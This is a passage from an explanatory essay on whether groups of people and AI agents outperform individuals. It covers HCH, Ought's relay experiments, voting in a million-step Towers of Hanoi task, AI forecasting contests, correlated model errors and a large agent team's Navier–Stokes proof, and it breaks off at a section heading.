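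Finally, a tree can contain errors that no copy in it can detect. A copy near the bottom may produce an argument that is wrong but very persuasive. The copy above it is convinced and passes the argument on, paying less attention to duller but sounder answers. A tree with millions of copies is likely to produce some arguments like this, and the most persuasive will be passed up furthest. Voting may not help, because exact copies of Hugh who receive the same question will give the same answer. He would have to vary the question or give them different evidence.

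Factories and markets show that people can divide some work extremely well. But HCH would have to divide almost any problem, including those nobody has solved.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a research organisation, used two purpose-built web apps to test whether people could solve problems in small pieces (Ought, 2018). Mosaic users broke questions into smaller ones, much as in HCH, while Relay users could find their own ways of dividing the work.

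*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers used Relay in late 2018 to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. One problem asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

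The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person to finish.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made a lot of progress, but a mistake in one line of code remained to the end because nobody could understand the program and find the error in ten minutes. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read them. The work went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

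This is only weak evidence against splitting problems. The players were inexperienced and spread thinly across the problems, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought did not run a careful comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient when they work in relay.

Ought then turned to an easier task, checking an argument instead of producing one. Ought (2020) reports an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw just one step, such as a smaller claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true.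 The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. Without any evidence, judges did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. With one-level arguments, it was right 65% of the time, and the difference is too small to show that the extra level helped.

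Even the 69% is optimistic, because the researchers chose the passing mark and the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the results. With a more ordinary choice, accuracy was 59%. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

Requiring every step to pass also makes it harder for true claims to succeed. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes only 66% of the time.

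Many of the errors came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Elsewhere, the review made clear that they were immature adults, one a college graduate, but no short quotation could show this. In other cases, the smaller claims were accurate but together did not quite establish the main one, and judges failed to notice what was missing.

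This experiment tested whether people who each saw a small piece of a review could recover what an expert who had read it all already knew. They only partly succeeded. The experiment could not show a group outperforming an individual, because the expert decided which answers counted as right.

### A million steps without an error

Language models suit this kind of work better than people do, because they can do a million tiny tasks without getting bored. But early models made too many mistakes. In an experiment by EleutherAI, an AI research group, GPT-3 solved 66% of simple arithmetic problems when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nested brackets, step-by-step accuracy fell to 17%, because a mistake at any step made the final answer wrong.

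*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined tiny steps with voting. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more. This test used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

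A fresh agent made each move. It saw only the previous move, the current position of the disks and a rule for choosing the next move. It returned its move and the new position, which were passed to the next agent. Every agent used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap even then.

Instead of asking a fixed number of agents about each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If agents are right with probability p and all the wrong ones give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

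pᵏ/[pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

Most steps need only k votes, because the first k agents agree. The system asks more agents only when they disagree, so the extra votes go to the difficult steps. If agents are right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of three, as the researchers did, raises that to 99.9%.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task twice as long takes only slightly more than twice as much computation. Giving each agent more steps takes far more computation, because two agents have to get a whole sequence right before their answers match. By the paper's formulas, if agents are right 99% of the time at each step, solving a million-step task in pieces of 1,000 steps would take about 17,000 times as much computation as solving it one step at a time.

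The system also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words). An agent that wrote a lot had usually become confused. Accuracy was around 99.9% for short answers but only about 90% for those over 700 tokens. Discarding these answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps where the first two agents were both wrong.

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake, but one move nearly went wrong and needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and several agents mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. The agents shared a weakness that this position happened to expose.

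### Why the puzzle is a favourable case

All the agents used the same model, which could not have solved the puzzle in one attempt, so the group clearly beat its best member. But an individual could also solve the puzzle. A person who knew the rule and made one move per second would finish in 12 days, and a short computer program would take seconds. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks reliably, not to produce a solution.

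The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split into small tasks. The researchers gave every agent a rule for solving it, so no agent had to work out a strategy. The rule alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg round and making the only other legal move. Each step therefore has exactly one right answer, and the software can count identical answers as votes. Apart from the rule, an agent needs to know only the position of the disks and the previous move, so splitting the task loses no context. The steps are also about equally difficult, and the researchers could test a sample beforehand because they already knew the answers.

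Few important problems are like this. Writing a law or designing a drug has no fixed list of steps, and two good answers to the same question may have little in common. Meyerson and colleagues leave this kind of insight to future work, and acknowledge that some important problems may not split into easy steps, or that finding the right split may take too much computation. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents both split a multiplication problem and solve the parts. With enough voting, the system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly, and it reached 95% accuracy with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards agents that divide problems for themselves, although multiplication also has one right answer and a well-known method.

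Later work has mostly stayed close to such puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) tests one-step agents on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places, and its prompts also include a strategy. It studies how models can recover from errors in long tasks, which matters because an agent that sees only the current position can't tell whether an earlier agent made a wrong move. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors close to zero. It cites the million-step result as an example of the same principle, but not an exact match, because the theory assumes checks with fixed outcomes, while Meyerson and colleagues relied on repeated random samples.

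On less orderly tasks, agents often overlook evidence of their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of the failed runs it examined contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. In 44 runs, an agent assigned to check the work approved something wrong. Most of these errors began with a bad decision or an invented fact, while others came from a faulty handover between agents, a misread observation or a defective task description. Voting on the next step would not catch a mistake in the task description, because every voter would work from the same description.

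## Crowds of AI forecasters

Asking a language model for a probability costs so little that anyone can put together a crowd of models in minutes. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, without letting them search the news. It compared their median answers with those of about 900 people who had entered the tournament.

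An earlier study had found that GPT-4's forecasts were no better than answering 50% to every question. The twelve models together beat that baseline, and their accuracy was not significantly different from the human crowd's. But 31 questions are enough to rule out only a large gap between the models and the human crowd, and those models are now far out of date.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

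The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of contests for bots, which are AI systems that research questions and submit forecasts without human help. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chooses for their forecasting records, answered 99 of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the results.

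The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see what the professionals had said. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

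The head-to-head score for each question is

100 ln(p_bots/p_pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the professionals give an event 80% and the bots give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 ln(0.7/0.8) = −13.4. If it doesn't, the teams gave 20% and 30% to the actual outcome, so the bots score 100 ln(0.3/0.2) = 40.5.

The table shows the bots' average score in each contest. The last column converts that score into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome when the professionals gave it 80%.

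| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests but in neither of the 2026 contests. The spring result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies a margin of about six points. The summer gap was smaller but measured less precisely, so either side could have been several points better.

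Better models explain part of the bots' improvement, and better software around the models explains some of the rest. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give different models the same short prompt and combine five forecasts from each. In earlier contests one of these usually finished in the top ten, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th. The bots above it mostly did more research. The winner ran several news searches in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question.

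These contests compare groups, so a tie does not show that either group beats its best member. Individual professionals also did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and in summer professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. This comparison somewhat favors the professionals, because they could read each other's forecasts before finalizing their own. Their individual scores therefore partly reflect the group's knowledge, while the bots gained from one another only when Metaculus combined their answers.

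Bots have placed near the top of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that people came first and second in the spring Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that by 20 August bots held first place and four other places in the top ten of the summer Cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these placings to exhibition results. With so few questions and hundreds of entrants, whoever finishes at the top is partly lucky.

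### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test called ForecastBench. In July 2026 it announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from it.

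Cassi's system is a small crowd of models. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

ForecastBench and FutureEval both found near-equality between AI and human forecasters, but their methods differ. FutureEval's professionals answer the same questions as the bots at the same time. ForecastBench's 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered later sets. The Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

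ForecastBench and FutureEval also use different questions. Software generates half of ForecastBench's questions from templates, using data series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The template questions favour a system that can quickly look up how often a series has risen or fallen, and AI matched the superforecasters on them in May, two months before a system ranked above the superforecasters on the other half. FutureEval has no such templates, and about two fifths of its spring questions needed a number or a choice among several options instead of a yes or no.

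Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench also tests superforecasters in an unnatural way. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that people forecast better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) complained instead that the comparison is unfair to the models, because it sets a single model against the median of a crowd. This no longer applies to the leading systems, which have since become crowds themselves.

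FutureEval is therefore the better test of whether people still have an advantage. Its main weakness is that 99 questions are too few to reliably detect a difference of one or two points.

We can't infer from equal scores whether AI will go on to do much better. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Alexander doubts this but has found no decisive argument against it, and expects that we will know who is right in the next year or two.

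### How much of the accuracy comes from market prices

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see what the market price was ten days before their forecasts are due. A system that copied this price would do fairly well without any judgement of its own. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates how a forecaster who simply copied the market price would score on ForecastBench, which converts Brier scores into an index where higher is better and always forecasting 50% earns 50 points. Copying the price would earn 70.9. ForecastBench's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

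Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. The price significantly outperformed 442 of them, and no entry did significantly better than the price after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison is slightly harsh on entrants, who were given an older, less accurate price, although some may have looked up a newer one.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. If Dominus had tested only those two, both would have beaten it significantly. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, but only 57 of the market questions they answered had resolved.

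*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a company study of 25 rounds of ForecastBench, similarly found that leading general-purpose models added almost nothing beyond the price, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added about ten times as much in the one round for which their forecasts were available. A model can therefore score well mainly by passing on what human traders know. FutureEval's bots can also search for market prices, but so can the professionals, and many FutureEval questions have no corresponding market.

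### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

Adding bots to a team helped only up to a point. In the spring contest, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the team of professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Four bots did best, but the differences between these small teams could easily be noise. Larger teams did worse, and the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26.

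Comparing the top bot with the small teams is a fair test of the middle bar, because Metaculus had ranked the bots on other questions. The small teams probably beat their best member, but by only two or three points, and the comparison covered 99 questions.

The team may have done worse as it grew because Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new bot was a weaker forecaster than those already on the team. Another possible reason is that the bots made similar mistakes, though among equally good bots, correlated errors would stop a larger team from improving without making it worse.

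The two causes do the most harm when combined. Suppose a crowd has ten strong bots, each with a typical error of 10, and 90 weaker ones, each with a typical error of 15. The table shows the typical error of their average, first if the bots' errors are independent and then if the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.77, which is what *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found between AI models.

| Correlation between bots' errors | Ten strong bots | All 100 bots |
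|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 | 8.9 | 12.7 |

Adding 90 weak bots halves the error if the bots' errors are independent, because their mistakes cancel out. If the errors are highly correlated, the weak bots make larger versions of the strong bots' mistakes, and very little cancels.

Metaculus used medians for most questions, but a median doesn't limit the influence of mediocre forecasters when they are the majority. The ten best bots made up less than 4% of the summer crowd, so they had little influence on its median. Organisers who use AI forecasters should therefore choose a few with good records, then look for others that make different mistakes.

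### Different models, same mistakes

Models that make different mistakes are hard to find. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions and how some of them rated job applicants. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

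Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Part of this may come from the tests, because two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake if the answer key is wrong. Still, the pattern also appeared in the ratings of job applicants, which had no answer key of that kind.

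Later results look worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but voting could not identify which one.

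These questions test knowledge, and many models can choose the same tempting wrong option. Forecasts of future events give models more room to differ, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found its correlation of 0.77 in forecasts.

Having another model review the answers doesn't necessarily help. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' work was too generous to those less accurate than itself, because it counted the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A system like Cassi's, in which a model reads several forecasts and decides between them, could have the same weakness.

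The most useful addition to a group may therefore be a model that is slightly worse than the others but different from them. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work for the forecasting company Mantic, tested this on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025 in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. Each team made five forecasts per question, drawn from five available models with no more than three from any one model, which allowed 101 possible teams.

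The best team used two forecasts from an openly available model that Mantic had trained to forecast, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Aitchison and colleagues then measured how much the score fell when they removed a model and chose the best team without it. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, even though it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing Mantic's model lowered it by 0.6 points. Removing Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

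These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so some of its advantage is probably luck. The general conclusion is more secure because it follows from the mathematics of averaging.

Groups of AI forecasters need variety even when their members discuss the question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that models forecast better after discussing a question with different models, but not after discussing it with copies of themselves. It also cites a method that gives each agent its own part of the evidence, which kept the agents from simply following one another and led them to revise their forecasts more substantially. This is an easy way to add some variety to a group of copies, although they will still reason about their evidence in the same way.

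### People and models together

People may be the best source of mistakes that differ from those of AI models. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two of their models the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own forecasts. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and AI forecasts worked even better. The models gave the human median too little weight when they revised.

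AI can also help human forecasters directly. The survey describes an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. The experiment doesn't show why. The assistant may have supplied facts, or having it to argue with may have made people think harder.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Good measurements of what people add to the strongest AI systems of 2026 are lacking, but the FutureEval results give a lower limit. If someone had averaged the two teams' forecasts on every question, the average would have scored at least as well as the midpoint between the teams' scores, and better wherever the teams disagreed, because the logarithm is concave. In summer, this combined forecast would have trailed the professionals by at most 0.13 points per question.

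Suppose two events both happen. The professionals gave them 90% and 60%, and the bots gave them 60% and 90%, so the teams tie. Averaging their forecasts gives 75% for both events, which beats each team by 2.0 points per question.

The benefit of averaging the professionals' and bots' forecasts depends on how often the two teams disagree. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The teams therefore did not always give the same answers, and an average of their forecasts would probably have beaten both. If the two teams are equally accurate, averaging cuts the squared error by 10% when their errors have a correlation of 0.8 and by 25% when the correlation is 0.5.

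People who only approve or correct an AI system's forecasts may add much less than people who forecast separately. Good Judgment says it has not seen AI match its superforecasters in its own small sample, and it always keeps people involved in client work. It also argues that people are better at resisting overreaction, citing the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Futures prices swung towards an end to the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment chose this example, so it is only weak evidence that people usually do better under stress.

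De Neufville thinks human judgement matters less than he once believed. People often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He now asks how much human supervision these systems still need.

The comparison is also becoming less clear because the best human forecasters already use AI for research. A 2026 contest between professionals and bots partly compares people using AI with AI alone, and a tie suggests that the people are not adding much on these questions. If people get their information from the same models as the bots, their errors will become more similar, and averaging their forecasts with the bots' will help less.

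### Claims of trading profits

If AI forecasters are good enough to beat market prices, their owners should be able to make money. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

Alexander believes these claims, but they come from people who sell AI forecasts, and he didn't report any trading records. Founders whose companies lost money also have less reason to talk about it. Turning $35 into $2 million takes almost 16 doublings, about one every two weeks, which would be extraordinary even for a trader with a large advantage.

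The profits could be real even if no AI system beats market prices overall. ForecastBench scores a forecast on every question, while a trader can ignore thousands of well-priced contracts and bet on the few that look wrong. A bot can also check hundreds of small markets every week, more than any person has time for. This takes speed and patience but not necessarily better judgement. The first founder told Alexander that he could not repeat his success, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and rival bots were competing for the rest.

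There is somewhat better evidence that AI is strong in finance. Preseen's bot finished ahead of every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. This is only one contest, though, and the company's systems have had both good and bad seasons in the wider Metaculus Cup.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

In most forecasting contests, entrants predict whether something will happen within a few months. Decision-makers more often want to know what will happen if they choose one option instead of another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses how little anyone knows about how well AI predicts the effects of such choices.

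Anyone can ask an AI forecaster a conditional question, such as how likely a recession is if a central bank raises interest rates, without the refunds that conditional markets need. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters. The Institute is working on a new test.

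Causal questions are harder still because, as with conditional markets, a decision can be a sign of trouble that was already coming. One proposal is to have an AI system make many conditional forecasts that also specify the state of the economy, the price of oil and anything else that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people to forecast but not for software. This method would still miss any factor that nobody thought to include, and errors in the conditional forecasts would carry over into the answer.

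Causal forecasts are difficult to check because nobody can rerun history. The Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see what difference the decision makes. A good result would show that a system can tell cause from correlation in a game, where the rules are fixed and much simpler than in a real economy.

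Forecasters have also done badly on questions about AI itself. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it did. This miss alone could be bad luck, but Alexander lists many other forecasts that also underestimated the speed of AI progress.

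Long-range questions are the hardest to test. Alexander asked two companies' AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a 7% chance, after five minutes of work that cost $8 and drew on 212 sources. The other gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring but may mean little, since the two systems probably rely on similar models and use many of the same sources. The forecasts can't be scored until 2040, and researchers can't easily use old long-range questions instead, because a model trained in 2026 may have the outcomes in its training data.

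## Large teams of AI agents on hard problems

Mathematics is one of the clearest tests of what large teams of AI agents can do because a computer can check a proof within hours, much sooner than anyone can score a long-range forecast. The best-known case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which a team of about 10,000 agents solved in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

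The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay that way or can develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Proving A or B would show that the fluid always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that smooth motion can break down, even if any outside force acting on the fluid is smooth.

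### Four days in September

On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had just seen a jump in the performance of a model they were still training, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups, and agents could message others in their own group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B while others tried to prove C or D.

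The agents also received some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even when no outside force acts on it. This surprised the staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target and changed the effort in several ways:

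- They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.
- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
- They encouraged different groups to try different approaches.
- After a while, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote new prompts based on them.

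On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, the group of about 10,000 proved statement C, which also established D. The Euler proof had taken about 50 of those hours, so the remaining work took at most 38. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. As it shrinks, it spins faster, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite.

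The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents, that is an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. They sent only one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did far more thinking than communicating. The groups worked separately for some time before staff passed ideas between them, which resembles the sparse networks that Centola recommends for complex problems.

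### How much the team contributed

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents' proof relied heavily on a method developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution to the equations, into a new solution that has a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force may not be smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents' main achievement was to overcome this obstacle.

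Another team had got past it for the Euler equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on these problems for almost a year with several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that an Euler fluid can develop a singularity under a smooth force. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved this first.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's team began to focus on the role of the outside force only after hearing about this work. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, suggests that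 the rumour itself may have mattered, because knowing that somebody has found a solution makes it much more attractive to spend millions of dollars looking for one.

In four days, the agents settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. This appears to meet the highest of the three bars, doing what no individual could do in any practical time, though this isn't certain because specialists were already close. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to finish the proof themselves.

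The middle bar is harder to judge. All the agents ran on the same model, so the team's best member is one agent working alone. OpenAI did not report giving the same 130 billion tokens to a single agent, or to 100 agents instead of 10,000. The model also improved partway through, and people chose the target, supplied the Euler proof and decided when to share ideas. Any of these could explain much of the success. A hundredth as many agents produced the Euler proof, which is a reason to doubt that the team had to be so large.

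The agents attempted six Millennium problems and succeeded only on Navier–Stokes, although OpenAI moved agents off the other five before they had much time to work on them.

A larger batch of results in October 2026 involved much less human help. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Close human steering is therefore not always necessary. The batch also gives a success rate, counting both solutions and progress, of about 9%, which could not be calculated from a single result. But a system can divide a problem among many agents after receiving one prompt, so the October results are no better than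 the Navier–Stokes proof for separating the agent team's contribution from the model's.

### One agent or several

To isolate the effect of teamwork, researchers have to give one agent and a team the same model, the same tools and the same number of tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind. It counts a system as a single agent if one model does all the planning and acting in a single loop, even if that model checks its own work. The experiment compared this arrangement with four kinds of team:

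- Independent agents work separately, and the system combines their results at the end.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and collects the results.
- In a decentralised team, agents discuss the work directly with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk among themselves.

The researchers tested 180 combinations of design, model and task, using models from three families. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's costs while another studies its revenue. On a web research task, decentralised teams did 9% better than a single agent, while centralised teams did barely better.

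Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at a planning task based on the game *Minecraft*. Players craft objects from materials, and each object uses up materials that later steps may need. An agent that plans one step without knowing exactly what the others have done can easily ruin the plan.

A fixed token limit makes this worse. Suppose the limit is 100,000 tokens. One agent can use them all on a single line of reasoning. If four agents split them equally and each use a fifth of their share on messages, each has only 20,000 left for thinking. That can be enough when the task has four separate parts, but not when it needs one long argument.

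Teams also became less useful as the single agent got better. Once one agent scored above about 45% on a task, adding others usually brought little benefit or did harm. By the paper's measure, independent agents amplified errors about 17-fold compared with a single agent, while centralised teams, where a coordinator helped contain mistakes, amplified them about fourfold.

The figures come from small teams of 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what 10,000 agents can do in late 2026. The difference between parallel and sequential tasks will probably last longer, because it depends on how the steps of a task depend on each other rather than on how clever the agents are.

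### The price of speed

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises a more recent analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord. In Ord's example, a team of four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they worked at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time.

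Ord describes the general pattern with a number λ, which economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter when they study human researchers. If n agents use t tokens each, they perform as well as one agent that uses

n^λ × t

tokens. If λ were 1, agents would never get in each other's way. In the four-agent example, 4^λ = 2, so λ is 0.5. Ord estimates that multiplying the number of agents by ten has the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

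The team is n^λ times as fast as the single agent and uses n/n^λ times as many tokens in total. The table extends Ord's range to larger teams.

| Agents | Times faster than one agent | Times as many tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| 100 | 9 to 25 | 4 to 11 |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 | 8 to 37 |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 | 16 to 123 |

If the pattern held for the Navier–Stokes effort, one agent could have found the proof with between 1 and 8 billion tokens instead of 130 billion. But at the speed of OpenAI's agents, counting all 88 hours as working time, it would have taken between ten months and six years.

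The range is wide because small differences in λ compound over four tenfold increases. One agent also might not be able to keep going for so long, because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In an online discussion, Ord gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose window is 1 million tokens. An agent that writes more than this has to replace its earlier work with a shorter summary, and it may lose something important each time. A billion tokens would fill the window a thousand times. Ord expects a single agent's progress to slow somewhat beyond this point, which could make a team the better choice for very large budgets.

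### Steps that have to wait

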